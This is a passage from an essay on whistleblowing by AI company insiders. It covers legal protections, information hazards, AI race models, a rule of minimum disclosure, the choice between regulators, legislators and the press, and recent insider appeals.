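The exception covers employees, contractors and consultants, including outside testers. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from her.

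If the engineer with the hidden weapons result suspects that hiding it broke SB 53, the exception lets her give the full result to an official in confidence, even if it reveals valuable details about the model. She doesn't have to be right about the violation. She can also show the result to an attorney first and ask whether she has understood the law correctly.

If the company instead publishes the result honestly and releases the model anyway, she may think the release reckless, but the exception doesn't apply unless she suspects that it is illegal. The exception also doesn't apply if she gives trade secrets to a journalist, whatever the company has done. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Many whistleblowers have no such intent, but the company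 could still sue them for damages.

The exception also doesn't permit anyone to obtain information unlawfully. An engineer may report a test result she saw in the course of her work, but the U.S. Code does not excuse her if she breaks into a manager's account to find the emails about it.

Finally, Congress granted immunity from liability under trade-secret law but did not mention breach of contract, so the engineer's company might try to sue her for breaking the agreement she signed. The Institute for Law & AI reports that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers because enforcement would harm the public. But an employee can't be sure in advance that a court will refuse, and the prospect of a lawsuit may deter her even if she would win. Bullock and Arnold support the pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly because it would prevent companies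 from using contracts to take away the rights it creates. Like the existing exception, the Act would not protect disclosures to the press.

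## When revealing a secret could itself do harm

An engineer's complete test result could help somebody build a weapon, even if the law allows her to give it to an official and her promise of secrecy doesn't cover it. If the result includes the questions that got useful advice out of the model, anyone who obtains a copy can ask them again.

Revealing a secret can pose an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the standard account. It doesn't cover harm from false information, so a false alarm is a separate problem. An information hazard is often worst when the insider is right, because attackers can't use a method that doesn't work.

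### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be dangerous. One of the most relevant here is the *data hazard*, in which the danger comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Skilled people who learn that something is possible can often work out the rest, and no longer have to fear wasting their time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) repeats a saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built.

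An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find an effective one. In Bostrom's example, a country that talks mainly about defending itself against viruses suggests to its enemies that viruses are more promising than explosives. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

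### What an insider might reveal

| Information | Example | Main hazard | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision or broken commitment | Managers left a test result out of the safety report | Rivals may lower their own standards | Low |
| The existence of a capability | The model gives useful help with a biological weapon | Ideas and attention | Medium |
| Methods | The questions that produced the help, or the training technique behind it | Data | High |
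| Model weights | A copy of the model itself | Data | High |
| Security weaknesses | How an intruder could reach the weights | Data | High |

These levels are only a starting point. The sentence "Managers refused to fix the fault in the system that stores the weights" describes a decision, but thieves could also learn from it where to look. If Leopold Aschenbrenner had published his memo about OpenAI's security instead of sending it to the board, foreign spies would have read it closely. But confirming a capability that several companies have already announced adds very little danger.

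Some material looks safer than it is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that a set of test questions can be dangerous because somebody could train a model on them. It also advises caution about elicitation techniques (ways of getting a model to show an ability it doesn't normally display), especially those that took creativity or expert knowledge to find. An engineer might include such a technique in a disclosure just to prove that her team tested the model properly.

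### A model of an AI race

A disclosure can also do harm by changing how competitors behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c − s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but it also makes its victory more dangerous.

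A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability usually decides the race, and teams gain less by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety each of *n* teams chooses when no team can do better by changing its own choice. The answer depends on what the teams know, and in every case it can't go above 1:

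- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses *μ* / (*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

The last result is clearest when enmity is at its highest. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. The rival could drop every precaution and score 1.2, so the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without falling behind, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the chance would be 10 per cent.

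The formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally makes the race more dangerous, which they call an information hazard. In the table, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But AI companies already know a lot about their own models, so an insider who leaks a capability moves the race from the fourth column towards the fifth. The risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but falls from 56 to 42 per cent when there is less enmity and skill matters less. So even this model doesn't imply that every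 leak about capabilities makes a disaster more likely.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins outright and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release similar AI systems within months of one another, and any of these developers might cause a disaster. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work makes a product more useful. Each team makes one perfectly calculated choice and can learn about its rivals' capabilities, but not whether they have been careless. The model doesn't include a government that could intervene.

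Changing just one assumption can reverse the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, the chance that the leader wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and over 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 20. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except when small leads are highly decisive. An insider who worries about race effects therefore needs some idea of whether a few months' lead would settle anything.

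Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also provide some experimental evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people up in a game lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

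The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker. Since all the players could see how the race was going, the experiment doesn't test whether secrecy would have made them safer.

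The experiment suggests that news of a rival's carelessness may be as provocative as news of its progress. If an insider reveals that her company has stopped monitoring a powerful model, managers elsewhere may decide that they must stop monitoring theirs to keep up, so revealing even a broken commitment carries some risk. But the experiment had no regulators or customers, whereas a company that copies a rival's misconduct risks being reported to a regulator and losing customers.

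Leaked methods can help competitors catch up as well as alarm them. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use new technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a state that is behind may hold back from using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable. In these cases, a leaked training method could remove the main reason for restraint.

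### How quickly rivals catch up

If other developers will soon discover a secret themselves, keeping it only delays its spread. Suppose a model's ability to help with weapons would cause ten expected deaths a month once anyone could download the model. If such a model would appear in three months anyway, leaking the method now would cause at most 30 extra expected deaths by making the model available earlier. If it would take a year, the leak could cause 120.

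The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best models with downloadable weights were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. Both figures predate the models of 2026 and describe general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter, for example if a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data.

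Reasoning models show how much can depend on whether outsiders know that an approach works. OpenAI had its first one, Q\*, by late 2023. In September 2024 it released a preview of another, o1, but kept the training method secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. So a free equivalent appeared about 14 months after the first reports of Q\*, but only four months after the public could see what such a model could do. DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared, so seeing o1 was probably not the only reason it caught up so quickly.

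Companies can also lose secrets without any whistleblower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a developer could lose much of its lead through operations less ambitious than the theft of its weights. Bostrom suggests that a bigger technological lead may leak away faster, and that a country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If the same is true of AI companies, they can't credibly claim that a whistleblower's silence would have protected a training method for a decade.

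A delay of a few months before rivals catch up can still be valuable. It gives companies that make DNA to order time to improve their checks on customers, and it would matter more if AI greatly sped up AI research. Catch-up times are also irrelevant to some secrets. A security fault doesn't become public just because rivals build better models, and a thief who downloads the weights gets the company's model immediately.

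### Disclosures that slow a race

People sometimes race because they overestimate how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Bostrom writes that the physicist Richard Feynman thought it had been right to join the Manhattan Project, but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany couldn't get the bomb. If managers defend a hurried release by pointing to a rival that is in fact two years behind, revealing the gap could make the race safer.

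A disclosure may also lead to agreements or rules that change the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with *μ* at 2, a leak that makes capabilities public raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. If the leak also persuades the teams to cooperate and halves their enmity, the risk instead falls to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to encourage secrecy, which makes serious public debate about the dangers harder.

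Officials may respond to a leak by speeding up AI development instead of slowing it. A government that learns how powerful a model is, for example, may decide to build a bigger one. A report that shows recklessness without drawing attention to the model's power is less likely to have that effect, so the engineer should describe how her managers treated the danger and avoid calling the model the most capable in the world.

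### When companies exaggerate the hazard

A company that wants to hide a scandal can claim that the details are too dangerous to publish. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Delmas gives two examples of the US government apparently exaggerating the harm that revealing secrets would do. The Defense Department set up tribunals at Guantánamo Bay that did not let prisoners or their lawyers see the evidence against them, supposedly to protect national security. She argues that fairer procedures since 2006 have not endangered national security. The government also claimed that the Pentagon Papers put troops in Vietnam at risk, but she says no evidence ever confirmed this. AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, since secrecy protects their reputation and share price.

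An insider can test managers' claim that disclosure would be dangerous by asking what exactly an attacker would learn. If managers can't answer, or if they refuse to show the result even to officials who routinely handle secrets, the hazard is probably an excuse. A company that advertises its model's skill in biology to drug companies will struggle to argue that nobody should hear about that skill. But managers can be right about the hazard and still be hiding something, in which case the insider should leave out the dangerous details and report the rest.

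### The rule of minimum disclosure

The earlier formula for the value of a disclosure can show which details to leave out. Once it includes *D*, the harm that the information does whether or not the insider is right, the expected value is

*pB − (1 − p)C − D*

A whistleblower should include an extra detail only if it raises this total. A detail that makes the warning more convincing increases the benefit, *B*, but a dangerous one also increases *D*. The same test applies to extra readers, because each one makes a leak more likely, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each reader has an independent one per cent chance of passing a file on, the chance that it escapes is about five per cent with five readers and about 63 per cent with 100.

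Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure of her concern, a false alarm would lead to 2 expected deaths, and stopping the release would save 100 expected lives.

| What she reveals | To whom | Chance of stopping the release | *D* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's message only | One official | 10% | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| The message and a short summary of the result | One official | 20% | 0.5 | 17.3 |
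| The message, summary and full transcripts | One official | 22% | 3 | 16.6 |
| Everything | The public | 30% | 30 | −3.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why adding evidence can be wrong even when it makes the warning more persuasive. In expectation, adding the transcripts saves another 1.8 lives but causes another 2.5 deaths. Publishing everything gives her the best chance of stopping the release, but it does more harm than good.

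This suggests that a whistleblower should reveal only what is necessary for the warning, to the smallest group able to act on it. Telling someone who can't act creates some hazard for no benefit. If an official can't act without the transcripts, the whistleblower should include them, though perhaps only one trusted biologist has to read them.

Delmas has a similar condition for leaks of government secrets. The whistleblower must take serious precautions to minimise harm, including choosing recipients carefully and editing the material. She thinks Edward Snowden did this well because he gave his documents to experienced journalists, who edited them, instead of publishing them himself. She is more critical of how WikiLeaks handled the 750,000 documents from Chelsea Manning. It put them online unedited, which may have endangered soldiers, though apparently none came to harm. Her clearest example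 of a violation is the leak by Bush administration officials that exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA operative in order to discredit her husband.

The two rules often lead to the same result, but they treat harmless material differently. Delmas's condition allows a whistleblower to release thousands of pages if she has removed everything dangerous, while minimum disclosure requires a reason to include each page. The stricter rule suits AI because an engineer may not recognise the one sentence that would help a biologist do harm. It also protects the company's legitimate commercial secrets.

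Delmas is mainly concerned with secrets that the public ought to know and debate, so the whistleblowers she discusses go to the public, usually through the press. Minimum disclosure also allows this when only the public can act, for example when voters need to decide whether to accept a risk. It doesn't allow an insider to publish a weapons method so that public debate about it is better informed.

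Revealing very little can also be dangerous, because a few selected facts can mislead. If the engineer passes on the manager's message but leaves out his explanation that a second test had failed, she deceives the official. A warning should therefore include any important evidence against it.

### Reporting a hidden test result

The engineer wants to tell an official that her managers hid the weapons result, but not reveal how the testers got it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers reporting to each other could say a model has passed a certain danger threshold without giving the detailed results. She can do much the same.

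| What the official needs to know | What she reveals | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What the danger is | The model gave useful help with a biological weapon | The organism, and the step the model helped with |
| How good the evidence is | The model's version, the date, two useful answers in 20 attempts, and any doubts about the marking | The questions, the answers, and how testers got past the safeguards |
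| Whether managers knew | The message telling staff to leave the result out of the report | Unrelated messages in the same conversation |
| How to check | The test's reference number and where the company keeps the record | The record itself |

The official can then demand the full record from the company and have a qualified biologist read it somewhere secure. If the engineer is worried that someone will alter the record first, and she has proper access to it, she can also give the official its cryptographic hash. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the file's contents. The official could use it to detect tampering, but not to recover a deleted record.

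The official may find the whistleblower's report less convincing than the transcripts would have been, and the company might say that the result was a fluke. Asking the official to have the test repeated would settle the matter better than publishing the questions, since a list of questions doesn't prove that the answers were any good. If the company hosts the model itself, a private report also gives it a chance to block those questions. Once people have downloaded the weights, publishing the questions could remain dangerous for as long as anyone has a copy.

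## Regulators, legislators, the press or the public

The engineer with the hidden weapons result knows which details to leave out, but she still has to decide whom to tell. De George's fifth condition makes going public a duty only if there is strong evidence that it will prevent the harm. He had publicity in mind, but the condition makes equal sense for a private report to an agency. Effectiveness also matters to someone who is permitted but not obliged to speak, because even a disclosure that changes nothing exposes secrets and accuses people.

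### Four questions about each recipient

A recipient can prevent harm only if it understands the evidence, has the power to act on it, and does so in time. It also has to keep the evidence secure, because a careless recipient could pass the weapons advice to someone who would use it.

| Recipient | Can it understand the evidence? | Can it keep it safe? | Can it act? | Can it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
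| Regulator | Often, if it employs specialists | Usually | Yes, within its legal authority | Usually weeks or months |
| Legislator | With expert staff | In private, but not at a public hearing | Can question companies, demand documents and change the law | Weeks for a hearing, years for a law |
| Press | If the reporter consults experts | Depends on the newsroom | Can publicise the danger but not order anything | Days or weeks |
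| Public | Rarely without help | No | Can vote, protest or take precautions | At once for precautions, slowly for elections |

In the earlier example, a report to one official had a 20 per cent chance of stopping the release. That could be the product of an 80 per cent chance that he understands the result, a 50 per cent chance that he then has the authority and the will to intervene, and a 50 per cent chance that he does so before the release. An official certain to understand would raise the total only to 25 per cent, while one certain to intervene once he understood would raise it to 40 per cent. An insider should therefore pay most attention to the step at which a recipient is most likely to fail.

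Technical expertise and legal authority often belong to different agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute employs scientists who test frontier models, but it can't stop a release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the Act gives the office no specific power to halt a release. The office's lawyers might also need a biologist's help to judge the weapons result.

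In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. It would let federal officials stop dangerous training, but they would struggle to use this power. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and convince a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order to stop training would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible ten per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending".

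Legislators can ask almost anything, but they pass laws slowly. On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and a single colleague, Rand Paul, blocked the attempt. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) gives both men's arguments. Saxena reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared a House committee in July had reached the House floor by 17 September.

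Members of Congress may become more useful to insiders in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and their new majorities will give them control of committees with subpoena power. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to assess why AI systems malfunction and to inform Congress's response.

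Going public can also reduce an insider's later influence. For a report on AI risks commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024, the firm Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of four frontier developers. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* quotes Gladstone's chief executive as saying that many of those who shared worries expected to lose their say in future decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. That is a real loss if the insider has such a say, but it can also become a permanent excuse for waiting.

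### The order in European law

The European Court of Human Rights set out the usual order of recipients in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors in a case against police officers, and the office dismissed him. The Court found that this violated his freedom of expression, after considering six criteria:

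1. whether he had another effective way to get the wrongdoing corrected;
2. how much the information mattered to the public;
3. whether it was authentic;
4. how much damage the disclosure did to the employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith; and
6. how severe the penalty was.

Under the first criterion, an employee should go to a superior or another competent authority, and turn to the public only as a last resort, when the other routes are clearly impracticable. Guja had no established procedure to follow, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letters for months without acting on them. An insider can use the first five criteria to decide whether to disclose. The sixth can help her later in court, since it concerns only what happens to her after she discloses.

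The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) is more permissive about reporting to regulators. Member states must encourage people to report inside the organisation first where that would be effective and safe, but they must also protect those who go straight to a competent authority. The authority normally has to acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

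The Directive protects people who go public in a narrower set of circumstances. One is that they have already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time limit. The others require reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
- reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

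Three months is a long wait if a company releases a model every six weeks. The exception for imminent danger therefore matters more for AI than for most subjects, and releasing a dangerous model's weights is a good example of irreversible damage.

### Which recipients the law protects

An insider may choose a recipient who could do a lot of good and still have no protection if her employer fires her for the disclosure.

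| Law | Inside the company | Public authorities | Legislators | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Not listed | Not listed |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | A supervisor, or someone with the authority to address the problem | Regulators, the Attorney General and law enforcement | Any member or committee of Congress | Not listed |
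| EU Whistleblower Directive | The internal channel | Competent authorities, at any time | Not listed separately | Only under the conditions above |

The first row follows the text of SB 53 on FindLaw, and the second follows the bill as senators introduced it in May 2025. Neither list includes state legislators or city councils. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's older whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking to any government or law enforcement agency.

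The federal bill's best chance of reaching a vote may be as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues report that Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026.

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts reports of suspected breaches of the Act from people with a professional connection to such a provider, in any official EU language and any relevant format. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. A report could lead to more than a fine, because the European Commission, which the office belongs to, can restrict or recall a model in the EU.

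The AI Act covers companies that sell their models in Europe, wherever they are based, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the tool. She should see a lawyer first, because the exception in American trade-secret law covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials but doesn't mention foreign ones. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities either, and European law is unlikely to stop a Californian employer from firing her. The tool also accepts only reports of breaches of the AI Act, so it may be useless for reporting a danger that the Act permits.

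In the United States, an insider has to choose between several offices, none of which mainly handles reports about AI. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal whistleblower law create a hotline or designate an office to receive them. Such an office could handle trade secrets securely and send each report to the body best able to respond. This seems more likely to get reports to the right place than urging insiders to choose more carefully, because an engineer can't easily find out which agency employs a biologist.

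### When an insider can skip a step

The reasoning about internal channels also applies outside the company. Suppose a careful newspaper story would save 12 expected lives, net of the harm it does, while an official who stopped the release would save all 100. Telling the official first would be better if he had more than a 12 per cent chance of succeeding, even if waiting for him made the story impossible. In the example he has a 20 per cent chance, so the engineer should start with him. Three circumstances could push his chance below 12 per cent or make waiting pointless.

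If the company publishes the weapons result honestly and releases the model anyway, an American official may have no rule to enforce. The engineer then has reason to skip the official, but should try a legislator before the press, because legislators can question the company and propose a rule, and they need to know that one is missing. The engineer should also check whether another regulator has authority, since a release that is lawful in Texas may breach the AI Act in Europe.

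**The regulator is captured or politically constrained.** An agency is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. An insider needs specific evidence of this, for example that an official passed an earlier report to the company. A government that wants fast AI development is not captured for that reason alone, since voters may have chosen that policy. But political pressure can still make a report futile. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and signed an agreement that largely leaves companies to police themselves. A federal official might therefore hesitate to open an investigation, but a state attorney general or a congressional committee under the other party's control might not. Both are also better able to keep sensitive information confidential than a newspaper's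 readers are.

When danger is imminent, publicity can spread a warning quickly, but the public must be able to act on it. If AI agents are already attacking hospitals, for example, a public warning lets other hospitals disconnect their computers. But if a company plans to release a weapons-capable model tomorrow, ordinary people can do nothing to protect themselves, though managers who fear a scandal might postpone the launch.

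Wiblin is more optimistic about public pressure. He argues that events often move too fast for legislation, and that outrage works because many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing and executives fear losing them. If he is right, much of the power of publicity comes from the company's own staff, so it would work better against a company whose staff disagree with management and can easily find other work. That would also be a reason to tell colleagues before a newspaper, when they are allowed to know.

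### The press as watchdog

People often turn to journalists because they see the press as society's watchdog. In *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022) accept that the press can play this role but reject the usual reasons for giving it a special status.

One of those reasons is that the press is a "fourth estate", which checks the government on the public's behalf and protects the public's right to know. Ceva and Mokrosinska reply that the public never appointed the press as its agent. An agent has to pursue the interests of whoever appointed it, but most news organisations are private businesses that can pursue their own. The public also can't hold these organisations to account for staying silent. Ceva and Mokrosinska cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked whether anyone could have sued *The New York Times* if it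 had decided not to publish the Pentagon Papers. Journalists wrote their own codes of ethics and enforce them voluntarily.

Another reason is that journalists are experts at explaining complicated matters to a large audience. Ceva and Mokrosinska treat this as an empirical claim that may be false in a particular case. This caution is important for AI because a reporter who covers technology companies well may still be unable to judge a biological test.

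On one account, every member of a well-functioning society has a duty to hold others to account when its institutions fail. Anyone who learns of a failure, whether a civil servant, an activist or an editor, has reason to act on it. The duty can be more demanding for journalists when others have failed to act, or when journalists are better able to spread the information effectively and check it carefully. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, so an editor may hold back details that would endanger someone's life.

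This account is hard to apply to AI companies. Ceva and Mokrosinska concentrate on political whistleblowing, where officials hold power under a public mandate. A frontier developer has no such mandate, though it may be able to endanger the public as much as some government departments can. The watchdog duty they describe also stops at the border, so a British newspaper would need a different reason to report on a Californian company. They allow for humanitarian reasons, and a danger to everyone would surely be one.

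Their main conclusion is still helpful to an insider, because it makes the choice of the press depend on the particular newspaper and reporter, including any commercial ties. Dugan discloses in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. This hasn't stopped the newspaper from embarrassing OpenAI. The *Journal* was the first to report the company's dismissal of three safety researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

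A good reporter can also combine what many insiders know. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes an Axios report from November 2026 that claimed more than two dozen sources. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety when deciding whether to release new models. A reporter who hears the same worry from people in different teams has better evidence than any of them alone, provided they didn't get it from one another. Readers still have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the sources are and what they saw.

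### The "right to warn" principles

The employees who wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed an order of recipients for the AI industry. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with equity that someone has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
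3. It will let staff raise such concerns with any of these recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The third principle covers public warnings, which an employee could give at any time. The fourth covers disclosures, which would go first to the board, regulators and the independent organisation, in no set order, and last to the public. This sequence therefore requires less of insiders than De George did. The independent organisation, the most original part, could have expertise that a regulator lacks and be more independent of the company than the board is, but it would have no power to stop a release.

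Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected that the letter gave staff too much freedom. He argued that leaks from AI companies are themselves a risk, and that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if any of them might later reveal what they heard. The second point is serious, because safety researchers who aren't invited to meetings can't prevent much. But product teams can exclude critics even when nothing has leaked, and managers have little reason to listen to safety staff who can never speak outside the company.

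The objection is strongest against the fourth principle. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, but they didn't say who decides that a process has failed, how long an employee has to wait, how serious the risk must be, or how good the evidence must be. The EU Directive deals with the same problem by setting a time limit and listing exceptions.

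The letter's signatories agreed to use an anonymous process before going public, but only once an adequate one existed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies direct reports to people inside the company, so on a literal reading of that commitment, staff there may still go straight to the public. This was easier to defend in June 2024 than it is now. An insider who can make a protected report to California's attorney general should normally try that before revealing secrets publicly, even if her company never creates the process the letter asked for.

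### What followed recent appeals

People can easily credit an insider's appeal for changes it did not cause. An appeal caused a change only if, without it, the change would have happened later or not at all. This is more likely if the change came quickly, nobody had already planned it, and the people who made it were responding to the appeal.

OpenAI's exit terms passed all of these tests. The company dropped its threat to former employees' equity soon after Vox reported on it, and its chief executive apologised for the provision. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute the reversal to media coverage and note that the law offered little protection. Press coverage worked because readers needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong, and OpenAI could fix it by sending a letter. The problem with a dangerous model is harder to explain to readers, and withdrawing the model is far more expensive.

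Legislators responded more slowly to the insiders who testified in the Senate on 17 September 2024. The four witnesses included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reports that Saunders described long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let employees steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He asked for safety testing and protection for whistleblowers.

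Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill eight months after the hearing. The hearing may have helped, but Saunders and his fellow signatories had complained about the lack of protection three months before it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts got some conservatives interested in the subject. Congress had not passed the bill more than two years after the hearing.

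Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was an appeal to the public. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow down, though agreeing to this is much easier than doing it. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, calls Coxon the "tipping point" in a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they had kept private once they see others doing so. This is plausible, since colleagues soon backed him up. But OpenAI had already paused training, which suggests that his posts affected when executives spoke more than what they believed.

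The nonprofit Palisade Research then filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at ten per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

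Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some well-placed people hold these views, but not how many do. They were also published after the executives had called for a slowdown, so they can't have caused that call. They may have made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone eccentric, but such influence is almost impossible to measure.

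On 5 October, Coxon took his warning to the New York City Council, along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026) quotes the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena from the city.

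The hearing produced the sworn answers. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that even a one per cent chance would be unacceptable, and that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Menin called this "flippant at best". The statement is still useful to insiders, because an OpenAI employee who sees training go ahead without such a case can compare that decision with what the company told the Council.

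Council members were already considering their bills before the testimony, so it did not prompt them. Among other things, the bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay and create a city-run "kill switch". KSAT notes that even state governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state lines, and a city has less. Council members could understand the warning and respond quickly, but they can do little about how a company in California trains its models.

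### Outside evaluators

Insiders can sometimes also talk to the independent evaluators whom companies have begun to give access. This isn't strictly a disclosure if the company has authorised the evaluators to receive the information, but companies and employees may disagree about what the authorisation covers.

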